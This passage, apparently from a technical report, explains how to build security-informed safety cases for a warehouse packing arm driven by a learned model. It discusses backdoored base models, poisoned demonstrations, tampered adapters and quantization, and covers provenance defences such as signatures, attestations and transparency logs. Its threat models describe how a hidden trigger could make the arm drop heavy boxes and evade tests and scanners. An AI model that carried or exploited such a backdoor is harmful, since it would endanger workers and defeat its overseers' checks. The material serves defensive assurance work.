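The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, deals with tampering more directly. Its guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), has a chapter on security. The IET advises engineers who reuse third-party models, labelled data or software to check that these are suitable, genuine and free of tampering. It warns that a compromised component may have hidden functions that a particular input triggers. It also advises engineers to check training data and labels for signs of tampering. In one example, a facial recognition system lets an intruder into a hazardous facility because altered training data taught it to respond to sunglasses.

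The chapter also calls for a list of the system's software components, with their versions, sources and authenticity. In its chapter on verification, the IET asks engineers to check, for example by trying altered or unexpected inputs, that nobody has compromised the system.

These checks would fill much of the gap that AMLAS leaves in the packing arm's case. Checking that the base model is genuine would catch an impostor's copy, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted, because the file would be exactly what the publisher released. Checking that the model is free of tampering would again face the problems of testing and inspection. The IET refers readers to the standards body ETSI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for techniques to secure the supply chain, so the integrator still has to turn the advice into claims with evidence.

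The IET also advises keeping the system's design, training methods and model parameters confidential, because an attacker could use them to find inputs that cause failures. This isn't fully possible for the packing arm, since anyone can download its base model.

### Leaving security to other documents

A defender of AMLAS can reply that it was never meant to cover all this, since Hawkins and colleagues limit the method to the machine-learning component and say that engineers should use it alongside other standards. A method that also covered passwords, file servers and the vetting of vendors would be very large, and experts on training data are probably not the best people to write about intruders.

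Security specialists can also build their own assurance case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) considers this approach for industries such as car making, where many suppliers contribute components. Car makers already have experience with safety cases because the functional safety standard ISO 26262 requires them. If the packing arm had a good security case, its safety case could refer to it.

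The AMLAS patterns contain no such reference. They include an explicit assumption that the system safety process has correctly identified the component's requirements, but none that the suppliers were honest. Paterson and colleagues write that a safety argument holds only while its assumptions and context do. A team could conscientiously complete all six stages with poisoned demonstrations and end up with accurate evidence for an unsafe arm.

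Burton's notation helps to locate the missing assumption. A model M is safe if

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where A stands for the assumptions about the input and its surroundings, and G for what the model's output must guarantee. For the packing arm, A might include adequate lighting and G might be that the gripper stays closed while it carries a box. The honesty of suppliers is an assumption about M, and the formula takes M as given. The integrator could exclude the trigger through A, but only if it already knew what the trigger was.

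Only part of the safety case depends on this assumption. Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to set weaker requirements for the learned component when a conventional one provides protection. The packing arm's speed and force limiter protects against collisions, so the assumption matters most for other hazards, such as dropped boxes.

AMLAS also requires the system to stay acceptably safe when the model makes the errors that engineers have predicted. This could limit the damage from tampering, but the predictions draw on testing and verification results. If no test included the input that triggers the tampered behavior, the predictions may omit an error such as the gripper suddenly opening above someone's feet. The integrator would do better to list everything the gripper can physically do, whether or not a test has produced it.

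Relying on a security case to address tampering also works only if that case is good. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* found a notable lack of quality assurance for such cases in the literature. An integrator could therefore refer to a security case that nobody had checked for gaps, much as Ladkin feared with the security environment.

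The smallest fix is to state in the safety case the assumption that nobody has deliberately altered the demonstrations, the base model or the adapter. A reviewer could then ask who is responsible for that assumption and what evidence supports it. The integrator trained the adapter itself, so it may have training records and access logs. For the base model and the bought demonstrations, it may have little more than the names of the publisher and the vendor.

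## How a security-informed safety case changes the argument

If the packing arm's safety case just assumes that nobody altered the model, the integrator has no evidence to offer when a reviewer questions that assumption. A security-informed safety case also accounts for deliberate attack in its claims, arguments and evidence, so the honesty of suppliers and the integrity of files become claims that need their own evidence.

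In *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) went through the claims of an ordinary safety case one by one and considered what each would need if somebody might attack the system. Their example is a small device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient at a set rate.

### The 2013 outline case

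In slightly simplified form, the outline is:

- The device delivers its service acceptably.
  - It does so now.
    - Its users have the right training.
    - It has the right configuration.
    - The purchased device is acceptable.
      - The evaluated device is acceptable: it has the safety properties it needs, its makers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards, and its design keeps the risks of deployment low.
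      - The supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one.
  - It will do so in future, because it detects and responds to events such as a failed component.

The claim about the purchased device has two parts because nobody evaluates every pump. The supplier, the buyer or a third party evaluates an example, and a hospital then relies on its own pump being equivalent to it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud warn that this equivalence claim can be tricky to support when a digital system has had "small" changes.

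For the packing arm, the evaluated device is the model the integrator tested, and the delivered device is whatever the robot loads. If the two files are identical, equivalence is easy to establish. If someone quantized the model after testing, the integrator has to argue that the differences don't matter for safety.

### What changes when somebody may be attacking

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud say that the hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to revise how likely they think a hazard is to cause an accident. Suppose an untampered packing arm drops 1 box in 10,000, and 1 box in 50 is heavy. If weight doesn't affect the drop rate, the arm drops a heavy box once in 500,000 boxes, or about every 100 days at 5,000 boxes a day. The integrator might accept that, since a worker's feet would rarely be underneath. But an attacker could put the trigger that makes the arm drop a box only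 on heavy boxes, and send in several a day. The hazard analysis would still list falling boxes, but its estimate of their likelihood would be far too low.

The top claim needs an explicit threat model that states who might attack, with what access and resources, and what is assumed to be out of their reach. Ordinary safety cases often leave this implicit. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud also suggest a claim about resilience, the ability to adapt and recover when an attack gets through. They add that the device should not help anyone attack it or other systems, and should not leak information that makes an attack easier.

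The claim about the future has to cover malicious events as well as accidental ones. Protection also weakens as attackers improve, which may shorten how long equipment can stay in service. *Integrating Security within the Safety Demonstration of a Smart Device*, by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, gives the example of cryptographic hashes, which are used to compute tamper-resistant checksums and have become weaker over time. A scanner that detects today's backdoored adapters could become obsolete in the same way.

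The claims about training and configuration keep their wording but need more detail. They might specify, for instance, that a second person checks the configuration and that fewer people have access to the tools that change it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud match such claims to a US government catalogue of security controls, which includes separation of duties and giving each person only the access they need. These controls can stop an employee from swapping the packing arm's adapter, but they don't help if the vendor has already poisoned the demonstrations.

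A security-informed safety case requires a much wider search for vulnerabilities. Safety standards already require engineers to justify their trust in software tools, but mainly because tools can have accidental bugs. Engineers now also have to consider that a tool may have been designed or altered to insert malicious code or leave out findings. For the packing arm, this applies to the training software, the quantization program and the scanner that checks adapters. Someone could alter the scanner to pass one particular adapter, and it would still perform well on all the others.

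To keep track of who could do such things, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them. The packing arm's diagram would show which parts of the argument the publisher, the hub, the demonstration vendor and the makers of the tools are each responsible for. The integrator would see that much of its case depends on organisations it has no contract with.

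The equivalence claim also keeps its wording, but the paper singles it out as particularly significant for security. Ordinary checks have a fair chance of finding a manufacturing fault or a wrong version, but an attacker would choose a difference that those checks miss.

The outline is deliberately simple, and according to the paper, a real case would have to justify each claim more carefully. The outline shows where an attacker could break the argument, but the paper does not test whether a case built this way prevents more accidents.

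### From the outline to a code of practice

Bloomfield and Stroud later helped write a code of practice for connected vehicles and the systems around them. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published it as *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), better known as PAS 11281, and released a revised edition in April 2026. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publishes a code on the same subject for railways. Neither code covers a warehouse arm, but the integrator can borrow from both.

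The 2018 edition recommends an assurance case that covers how security affects safety, from first design to decommissioning. Assurance cases are a broader category that includes safety cases. When a product depends on other companies' parts, the manufacturer should obtain assurance material from those companies and include it in its own case. BSI prefers each supplier to provide a complete case but accepts that this may be impossible for off-the-shelf products. A base model from a public hub is an extreme example, because the integrator may not know who published it.

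BSI also tells manufacturers to consider "contamination" of the parts they buy, which can mean malicious code or unauthorised changes to data. Altered weights fit the second description. BSI says manufacturers should take all reasonable steps to check that parts are authentic and of trusted origin, and to find out whether they contain functions that could compromise safety. For ordinary equipment, it suggests auditing the supplier or requiring it by contract to disclose such functions. A contract could make a vendor liable for poisoned demonstration recordings, but a vendor that poisoned them on purpose would be unlikely to disclose it.

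Assurance cases should be reviewed every year, and more often where threats change quickly. In 2026, the packing arm's integrator would have had good reasons for extra reviews, including the July attack on Hugging Face and the Mir2k campaign in November.

Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, tried part of this approach on a research vehicle that uses machine learning to detect objects. They held a Hazop, a structured review in which experts ask what could go wrong with each of a system's data flows, and added malicious acts to the possible causes. They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the system, because anyone can buy a vehicle that is on sale and practise on it. The same reasoning applies to the packing arm, since anyone can download its base model.

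They found credible threats to the machine-learning components if an attacker could alter the data going in or coming out. Among other things, they recommended checking that the camera feed is live and the image is good. That check would catch a blocked or disconnected camera, but not a backdoor that responds to a clear picture of a real object. A Hazop of the packing arm would therefore need to include the weights themselves among the things someone might alter.

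Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher expect industry to find the code challenging, partly because developers of autonomous vehicles may build the functions first and add assurance and security later.

### Lessons from collaborative robots

Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, studied robots that share a workspace with people. They note that the process, the tool or the load is often more dangerous than the robot, just as a heavy box is more dangerous than the packing arm carrying it. Their example is a welding cell where an operator and a robot exchange parts in a shared area. The robot must stop if both are in that area at once and may resume only after the operator has left.

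In discussing security, they thought it highly unlikely that anyone could replace a robot in such a cell unnoticed, but accepted that someone could maliciously update its software. They therefore concentrated on how the robot identifies its user. With a learned controller, malicious updates become the main problem, because a new adapter can change every movement of the arm without changing its appearance.

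They also expect problems with evidence from suppliers. A robot contains parts from several vendors, who use parts from other vendors, and the documents needed for a safety or security argument may be poor or unavailable. A vendor may supply a security patch only as an executable, a finished program whose workings are hard to inspect. The packing arm's base model is equally hard to inspect from the start, before anyone patches it.

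They also warn that safety and security do not automatically survive when engineers turn a design into something more concrete, so the safety and security teams need to consult each other again at that point. This applies to the conversion step because quantization changes the design in this way, and an integrator could easily treat it as routine file handling that neither team needs to review.

Gleirscher and colleagues list problems but report no measured results. Several of these problems are harder for a robot with a learned controller than for the machines they had in mind.

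### The packing arm's case, rebuilt

The integrator can now replace its single assumption about tampering with separate claims. It first has to decide which attackers the case covers. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues grade attackers from A to E. Level A attackers have no access to the system, such as an unskilled person running other people's attack programs. Level B attackers have physical access, and level C attackers have a basic understanding of security engineering. Level D attackers are experts who can influence knowledgeable insiders, and level E attackers can also build custom tools and coordinate several attacks.

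This scale doesn't fully describe the packing arm's attackers, because the publisher of the base model doesn't have to break in. The threat model therefore needs to include each attacker's place in the supply chain as well as their skill.

The claims below concern the hazard of a heavy box falling on a worker. The last column shows whether available evidence can fully support each claim, given the attacker in that row.

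| Claim | Threat model | Evidence needed | Full support available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: the released model has no hidden trigger that makes the arm drop a box | The publisher, who controls the weights and the training | Behavioural tests, trigger searches, weight inspection, the publisher's training records | **No** |
| Base model: the integrator has the file that the publisher released | An impostor or an intruder on the hub, without the publisher's signing key | A digital signature, checked with a key from a separate trusted source | Yes, if the publisher signs its files |
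| Adapter: the demonstrations teach no hidden behaviour | The vendor or an employee, who can add or change recordings | Reviews of recordings, searches for errors that share an object, comparison with another vendor's recordings | **No** |
| Adapter: training used only the reviewed demonstrations and the chosen base model | One hostile employee, or an intruder on the training computer | Protected records of the files used, and a second training run by someone else | Yes, if employees don't collude and the two runs can be compared closely |
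| Conversion: quantizing the model brings out no hidden behaviour | The maker of the conversion tool, or a publisher who prepared the weights to misbehave after compression | Conversion with two unrelated tools, inspection before conversion and tests afterwards | **No** |
| Installation: each robot runs exactly the files that the integrator evaluated | An intruder on the file server or network, who can't alter the reference values or the program that checks them | Comparison of every file that affects movement with the evaluated copy | Yes |
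| Updates: no file changes without a new evaluation | Anyone who controls a source of updates after approval | Automatic downloads switched off, a signed approval for each version, logs from the robots | Yes, but each new model needs fresh evidence about hidden behaviour |
| Evidence: the test and scan results are genuine and complete | One hostile tester or toolmaker who hides findings | Repetition by other people with other tools | Yes, if the second team is honest and finds what the first one hid |

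The claims marked "No" are all that something is free of hidden behaviour. Testing and inspection can provide evidence for these claims but can't establish them. The other claims are that two files match or that people followed a procedure, and signatures and records can support these if the attacker can't forge them.

The "Yes" answers depend heavily on the threat model. For example, if the attacker on the file server can also alter the checking program on the robot, comparing the files no longer proves anything. An assessor should therefore spend as much time on the second column as on the evidence.

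The equivalence claim is easier to support if the integrator quantizes the model before testing it, because the installed file can then be bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. If the integrator tests the full-precision model and then quantizes it, the claim also has to cover the conversion. Quantizing first takes little extra work, but it doesn't show that the quantized model is clean. Using two unrelated conversion tools may not help much either if the publisher prepared the weights to misbehave after any similar compression.

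The integrator can also test whether a scanner is suppressing findings by giving it an adapter known to contain a backdoor. If the scanner raises no alarm, it either cannot detect the backdoor or has been altered to ignore it. An alarm shows only that the scanner reports that kind of backdoor, and someone may still have altered it to ignore another kind.

Three of the safety case's eight claims lack full support, so the case can't show that the learned controller will never drop a heavy box on purpose. The case could still be acceptable if something other than the controller protects the worker's feet. Otherwise, the integrator has to tell whoever accepts the risk that the gap remains and which attackers it applies to.

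### One joint case or two linked cases

The integrator could put all eight claims and the rest of the safety argument into one joint case, or its safety and security teams could each maintain a case and link the two where one depends on the other.

The best-developed proposal for linking safety and security arguments is the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, which Johnson and Kelly (2019) present in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*. They reject both full separation and full merger, and instead have the safety and security teams work independently but exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. Both teams use the same principles (for example, that the software must satisfy its requirements), so their arguments have a similar structure. A computer model connects the items in the two arguments, and when a vulnerability changes, the model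 updates the related hazards.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a non-profit network of safety engineers, has built on this framework. Its working group's guidance, *Security Informed Safety* (2025), explains how to structure a combined safety and security argument, which it calls a co-assurance case. The guidance also extends the technical principles of an earlier IET code of practice on safety and cyber security. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* lists guidance on evaluating risk, including the trade-offs between safety and security, as still in development.

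Limited expertise is a strong argument for linked cases. Johnson and Kelly point out that security teams are often small and short of skilled people, and may not be able to attend every safety meeting. A safety engineer who tries to do their work may not know enough to recognise a weak security argument. For the packing arm, few people are likely to understand both gripper forces and backdoors in adapters.

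A small integrator may prefer a single case to separate safety and security cases. It might have only three engineers, and maintaining two cases would double their paperwork. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues note that companies don't want to pay twice for assurance, or to find a conflict so late that they have to redesign the system. With one case, the same three engineers would at least see every claim.

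Linked cases also work only if the right links exist. Suppose a security analyst reads about attackers altering chat templates and files it as a problem for chatbots. If no link connects the packing arm's instruction template to the hazard of a dropped box, the safety team won't hear about it. A joint case would show the template and the gripper in the same diagram, although people could still miss the connection.

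Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can show attackers a system's weaknesses. The packing arm's case would contain the list of objects used in adversarial tests, the name of the scanner and the kinds of backdoor it misses. A hostile vendor with a copy could design a trigger to evade both the tests and the scanner. With linked safety and security cases, the team could state the number of objects tested in the safety case and keep the list in the security case.

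However, an assessor has to see the list to judge whether it is any good. BSI's 2018 code recommends arrangements for sharing information so that secrecy doesn't compromise safety. A joint case could also have a restricted appendix, so the need for secrecy is a weaker reason to prefer linked cases than it first appears.

There is little evidence on which approach works better. Johnson and Kelly observed in 2019 that no unified method had been widely adopted, but they describe the benefits of their own framework as expected. The UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) reports a lack of worked examples for integrating safety and human factors with its approach to secure design.

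For the packing arm, linked cases look better if the integrator has a separate security team, provided that all eight claims stay in the safety case. The security team can keep the detailed evidence and update it as attacks change. If the claims moved out of the safety case too, it would again rest on the assumption that someone else had dealt with tampering.

### Urgent patches and re-approval

Security and safety teams are most likely to clash over updates. Security teams want to install a patch before attackers use the flaw, while safety teams want to test any change to an approved system. Johnson and Kelly note that several major security patches may arrive before a single joint analysis is finished. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues also doubt that the usual approach to safety justification can keep pace with security.

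The flaw in LeRobot, which let an attacker run any code without a password, is a good example of the dilemma. Suppose the packing arm uses the affected software and a patch is available. Installing it immediately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the arm dangerous, and a retest that would reveal the problem takes 14 days. If a bad patch and a successful attack would do equal harm, waiting is better only when the chance of an attack is below

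1/1,000 ÷ 14 = 1/14,000

per day. Nobody knows the true chance, but the team only has to judge whether it is above or below this figure. Once a working attack is public and the robot is reachable over a network, most people would probably put it above.

The integrator could also disconnect the arm from the network during the retest, or stop it from handling heavy boxes. BSI recommends assessing an update's effects and verifying that it is authentic before installing it on a safety-related system. If the organisation delays an update, a designated person should approve the delay and the organisation should reduce the resulting risk where necessary. These rules prevent delays that happen only because nobody made a decision, but they don't settle the conflict.

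A case with separate claims makes re-approval faster. A patch to the loading software leaves the demonstrations and weights unchanged, so the integrator doesn't have to inspect them again. It still has to update the list of approved files and rerun the movement tests, since new software may do the same arithmetic slightly differently. A new base model would require much more work, because the earlier evidence about hidden triggers would no longer apply. The integrator can agree on these rules with its assessor in advance, so they don't have to settle them under pressure.

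Gleirscher and colleagues point out that organisations are rarely equipped to judge quickly what to do when a flaw is public but has no patch. A joint case might help a little, because one person could weigh both risks without waiting for a synchronisation point. But teams with linked cases can hold emergency meetings too, and the outcome probably depends more on who has the authority to stop the robots.

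### Whether confidence in a claim can have a number

A number would make these decisions easier. If the integrator could put its doubt about each claim at x₁, x₂ and so on, the probability that all eight claims are true would be at least

1 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈).

With 5% doubt about each claim, the probability that all of them are true is at least 60%. It could be as high as 95% if the claims are either all true or all false. To guarantee 99%, the average doubt per claim could be no more than 0.125%. By comparison, the integrator still had 0.15% doubt about the adapter after a clean scan, starting from a guessed 1%.

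Supporters of using numbers can reply that an explicit guess is better than one hidden behind a word such as "adequate". The calculation also shows how quickly small doubts add up across a long argument, which a reviewer can easily miss when approving each claim separately.

Johnson and Kelly argue that a single measure for safety and security risk discards too much information about uncertainty. They see a more limited use for probability, either to indicate how much confidence a system needs or to test which assumptions matter most. As a compromise, BSI suggests estimating the risk from attackers up to a stated level of capability and relying on resilience and incident management for stronger ones.

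Some parts of the packing arm's case can include useful numbers. For example, a reviewer who watches 100 random demonstrations has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 200 bad ones, whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. The integrator can't calculate the chance that the vendor wanted to poison the recordings. Multiplying the 87% by an estimate of that chance would give a figure that looked precise but was mostly a guess about the vendor's motives, so the case should report the 87% and describe the vendor in words.

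## Provenance evidence for models, adapters and updates

Five of the eight claims in the packing arm's safety case can be fully supported, and four of those five depend on signatures, protected records or comparisons between files. These are provenance evidence, which shows where a model came from, who worked on it and what they did. There are several kinds, and it is easy to assume that one proves more than it does.

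### What each kind of record proves

A hash is a tamper-resistant checksum. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing a single weight in a model changes the hash completely. The chance that an accidentally altered file keeps the same hash is about 1 in 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. If the hash of the file on the packing arm matches the hash that the integrator recorded after testing, the file is identical to the one tested. The match doesn't show who made the file, and the recorded hash has to be stored where an intruder can't alter it.

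Most models consist of several files, so the integrator lists the hash of each one and then hashes the list. For the packing arm, the list needs to cover the weights, the adapter, the template that arranges instructions, and the settings that convert the network's outputs into joint movements. Someone who edited those settings could double the length of every movement without changing the weights.

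A digital signature connects a hash to a person or organisation. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. To sign a model, the publisher calculates

s = Sign(private key, H(model)),

where H(model) is the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that s and the hash belong together. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. The integrator still has to know that the key is the publisher's and that nobody has stolen it. If the integrator takes the public key from the same hub page as the model, an intruder who replaced the model could have replaced the key too.

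An attestation is a signed statement about a process. For the adapter, it might list the hashes of the base model, the demonstrations and the resulting adapter, and state that a particular training program produced the adapter from the other two. The signature proves who made the statement, but the signer could be lying. A trusted execution environment makes lying harder. It is an isolated area of a processor where even the computer's owner can't easily interfere with a running program. The hardware measures the program and signs the statement with a key from inside the isolated area, so a dishonest owner would have to defeat the hardware to forge a statement.

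A transparency log is a record that people can add to, but whose existing entries nobody can change or remove unnoticed. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of it could detect the change. Proving that an entry is among a million others takes only about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million. The log doesn't show that an entry is true. Its main benefit is that it helps publishers discover misuse of their signing keys. If robots accept only logged signatures, a thief who signs a tampered model with a publisher's stolen key has to log the signature for robots to accept it, and the publisher can then find an entry it never made.

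A bill of materials lists a product's components with their versions and sources. For a model, these are the datasets, the base model, any adapters and the software. A bill of materials proves the least of the five kinds of evidence, because a supplier can leave things out. It is useful later, when somebody needs to find every product that contains a bad component.

### From training to start-up

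If everyone in the packing arm's supply chain kept these records, the process would go like this:

1. The publisher trains the base model, signs an attestation that links the hash of the training data to the hash of the weights, and adds it to a public log.
2. The integrator downloads the model and checks the signature with a key from the publisher's own website. It keeps its own copy, so later changes on the hub don't reach the robots.
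3. The vendor hashes each demonstration when recording it and signs the full list on delivery.
4. The integrator reviews the recordings and trains the adapter. The training computer signs an attestation with the hashes of the base model, the recordings, the training program and the new adapter.
5. The integrator merges the adapter into the base model, quantizes the result and records both conversions in the same way.
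6. The test team evaluates the converted model and signs a report that contains its hash.
7. A designated engineer approves the release by signing the list of file hashes, a version number and the type of robot.
8. At start-up, the robot's software hashes the installed files and compares them with the signed list. If anything differs, the software doesn't load the model.

The last step is reliable only if the program that makes the comparison is, so something has to check that program first. The usual starting point, called a hardware root of trust, is a public key in a part of a chip that software can't rewrite. The chip uses the key to check the first program that runs, which checks the next, and so on up to the program that loads the model.

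An intruder who swaps the adapter on the file server after step 7 now causes a mismatch at step 8. Rewriting a template on the hub after users have tested the model, as in the Mir2k campaign, fails because the robot uses the integrator's own copy and the signed list includes the template. If the testers evaluated a different model from the one the engineer approved, the hash in their report won't be on the list.

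*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that models range from under a gigabyte to more than a terabyte, and that the time to sign and verify them on ordinary processors grows in proportion to their size. The delay would hardly matter for the packing arm. A model with seven billion 8-bit weights occupies about 7 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes a gigabyte a second can check in 7 seconds. The same computer would take about 17 minutes to check a terabyte.

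### A valid signature on a tampered model

A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may already have been tampered with when its owner signed it. For example, the vendor could plant a hidden trigger in 200 of the demonstrations before signing them. The training computer's attestation would correctly show that it used those recordings, and the robot's software would confirm at start-up that the model is the one the engineer approved. Every check would pass, but the arm would still drop the box when the trigger appeared.

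A publisher's signature helps rule out tampering by others. Suppose an integrator estimates a 1% chance that the base model contains a backdoor, with 0.6% from impostors and intruders on the hub and 0.4% from the publisher. A valid signature removes most of the 0.6%, leaving a total of about 0.4%. These figures are guesses, but an integrator who worries mainly about the publisher gains very little from the publisher's own signature.

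Somebody also has to check the provenance evidence. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors in neural networks, examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which hosted 39 models and was then the most popular source of pretrained models. Model pages typically listed a hash, but the hash for Network in Network, an image-recognition model, did not match the file that users downloaded. The page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch.

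The page's history contained one other hash, which didn't match either. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. This was probably carelessness, but a hostile replacement would have looked the same to a user. Gu and colleagues also found 22 other pages that listed no hash. The Zoo's download program did check hashes, so people who downloaded models by hand were most exposed.

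Gu and colleagues also noted that an attacker who adds a backdoored model to such a collection can list a valid hash for it. They recommended that model repositories require digital signatures, which would have made it harder to impersonate a known publisher.

### Atlas

The most complete attempt to join these records together comes from three researchers at Intel. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that tracks a model from its data to its deployment, with six kinds of participant:

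- Producers make datasets and models.
- Computing providers run the training on the producers' behalf.
- Hubs store and distribute the results.
- Transparency services collect the signed records.
- Verifiers check those records against expectations that they set in advance.
- Model users run the finished model or build on it.

Spoczynski and colleagues assume that transparency services, verifiers and model users are honest, while producers, computing providers and hubs may be hostile and may work together. The attacker aims to get an honest transparency service to sign a tampered model. These assumptions fit the packing arm fairly well, because the publisher and the demonstration vendor are both producers. The integrator is harder to place, since it produces the adapter and also verifies and uses the result. A hostile employee there would be inside the part of the system that Atlas treats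 as honest.

Atlas runs a small program alongside each training job to record hashes of the job's inputs and outputs. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, which signs the record. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace an adapter back to its base model and from there to the training data. The verifier first checks the signatures and file hashes, then whether the job ran the expected software and operations. Finally, it follows the chain of earlier records as far back as its policy requires.

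The design assumes that the hardware and cryptography have no known vulnerabilities and that every organisation protects its keys. It does not cover attacks by users through a finished model's inputs, physical attacks on hardware, network flooding, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but less so for the packing arm, whose computer sits in a warehouse cabinet that a night-shift worker might be able to open.

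To test a prototype, Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned two models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training time rose by less than 8% in every case, which would be less than 48 minutes for an adapter that takes 10 hours to train. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half. The measurements are preliminary and neither model controls a robot, but the results suggest that the added time is a weak excuse for not keeping records.

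Graphics processors are a bigger problem because they do most of the arithmetic in training. Atlas protects data passing between the main processor and the graphics processor, but Spoczynski and colleagues report that hardware support for attesting the graphics processor itself was still a difficulty. The evidence is therefore stronger for the inputs and outputs of training than for the computation itself.

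Their defence against hostile producers is also weaker than their defence against hostile hubs. Tracking every input can expose a producer who hides one, such as a second dataset, but it doesn't protect against a vendor who lists poisoned recordings among its inputs. As future work, they suggest adding measurements such as backdoor resistance to the records, so that a verifier could confirm that a particular scan took place. Their security analysis is an argument about the design and includes no tests against attackers.

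### How widely developers sign models

The best-known signing standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for organisations to verify that models are authentic and untampered. A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, with a self-signed certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that issues signing credentials and keeps a transparency log.

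OpenSSF reports that it has built the standard into two hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. This doesn't help an integrator that builds on another publisher's robot model. OpenSSF warns that nothing on open hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face indicates that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. There seems to be no published figure for the share of Hugging Face models that are signed, which would be the most useful measure of adoption.

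The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) covers model producers and consumers separately and defines maturity levels for adopting signatures. For the packing arm, the consumer's side matters more at first, because a publisher's signature gives no protection until the integrator sets up a process to verify it and decides what happens when verification fails.

Two older software tools, SLSA and in-toto, cover the process that produces a file as well as the file itself. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) gives graded advice on protecting a program's build process and a standard format for recording it. In-toto lets a project's owner specify who must carry out each step and in what order. The packing arm's integrator could use it to reject any release that lacks the test team's signature. Spoczynski and colleagues found in 2025 that developers were only beginning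 to use SLSA for fine-tuning models, and thought in-toto might suit a model's whole life cycle.

Bills of materials for AI are at an even earlier stage, although regulations have already made software companies pay attention to software bills of materials. Spoczynski and colleagues knew of no system besides their own that used such a format to track a model's components. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recommends AI bills of materials as a defence against backdoors. In its pre-workshop survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, and people who attend a workshop on supply chains may be unusually aware of the problem. A bill of materials would improve visibility, but it would list the packing demonstrations by name and version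 without revealing the trigger inside them.

### Merged and compressed models

Comparing hashes works only while a file stays the same. Merging an adapter into a model and quantizing the result both change the file, so the file on the robot no longer matches the publisher's signature or the adapter's hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* points out that each such step needs a new hash and a new signature.

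The integrator can link the installed file to the approved inputs by making the conversion repeatable. It records the hashes of the input files, the exact version of the conversion program, the settings, and any sample data the program used to choose its rounding. A second engineer then repeats the conversion on another computer. If the two output files have the same hash, the installed file is what the recorded conversion produces from the approved inputs, and nobody altered it on the first computer. The match doesn't rule out tampering with the conversion program, because both engineers ran the same one.

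It also doesn't show that the converted model behaves like the original. For example, suppose a quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest 0.01. A base weight of 0.504 becomes 0.50. If the adapter adds 0.002, the merged weight is 0.506, which becomes 0.51, so the adapter changes that weight by five times as much as it did in training. With a base weight of 0.501, the merged weight would round to 0.50, and the adapter's correction would be lost. Across billions of weights, these errors usually balance out well enough for the model to keep working, but that isn't enough to support a claim about heavy boxes, so the integrator has to test the converted file.

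A safety case also needs the files from before the merge. A scanner that looks for backdoored adapters needs the adapter by itself, while behavioural tests should use the final file. The conversion record links the scan results to the test results. Without it, the scanned adapter might not be the one merged into the model on the robot.

Training is harder to repeat than conversion, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds away each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Two untampered training runs can therefore produce slightly different adapters.

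Engineers can force the operations in training to run in a fixed order, which usually slows training, and repeat the run on the same type of processor with the same software. Matching hashes then show that the adapter came from the recorded demonstrations and program. If the integrator doesn't do this, it has to decide how much difference between two runs to accept, and a careful attacker could keep a change within that limit.

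### Re-approval after adapter swaps and updates

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) that models and datasets change so often that malicious changes can be hard to tell from legitimate updates. It advises owners to record every change throughout a model's life. Good records also reduce the work of re-approval, because they show which of the old evidence still applies.

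When the warehouse starts packing larger boxes, the integrator sends out a new adapter. The evidence about the base model's origin and the loading software still holds, but the integrator has to review the new demonstrations, scan the new adapter, repeat the conversion and test the merged model. Test results from the old adapter don't apply to the new merged model because every movement depends on the merged weights, W + BA, and a trigger in the base model might stay dormant with one adapter and work with another.

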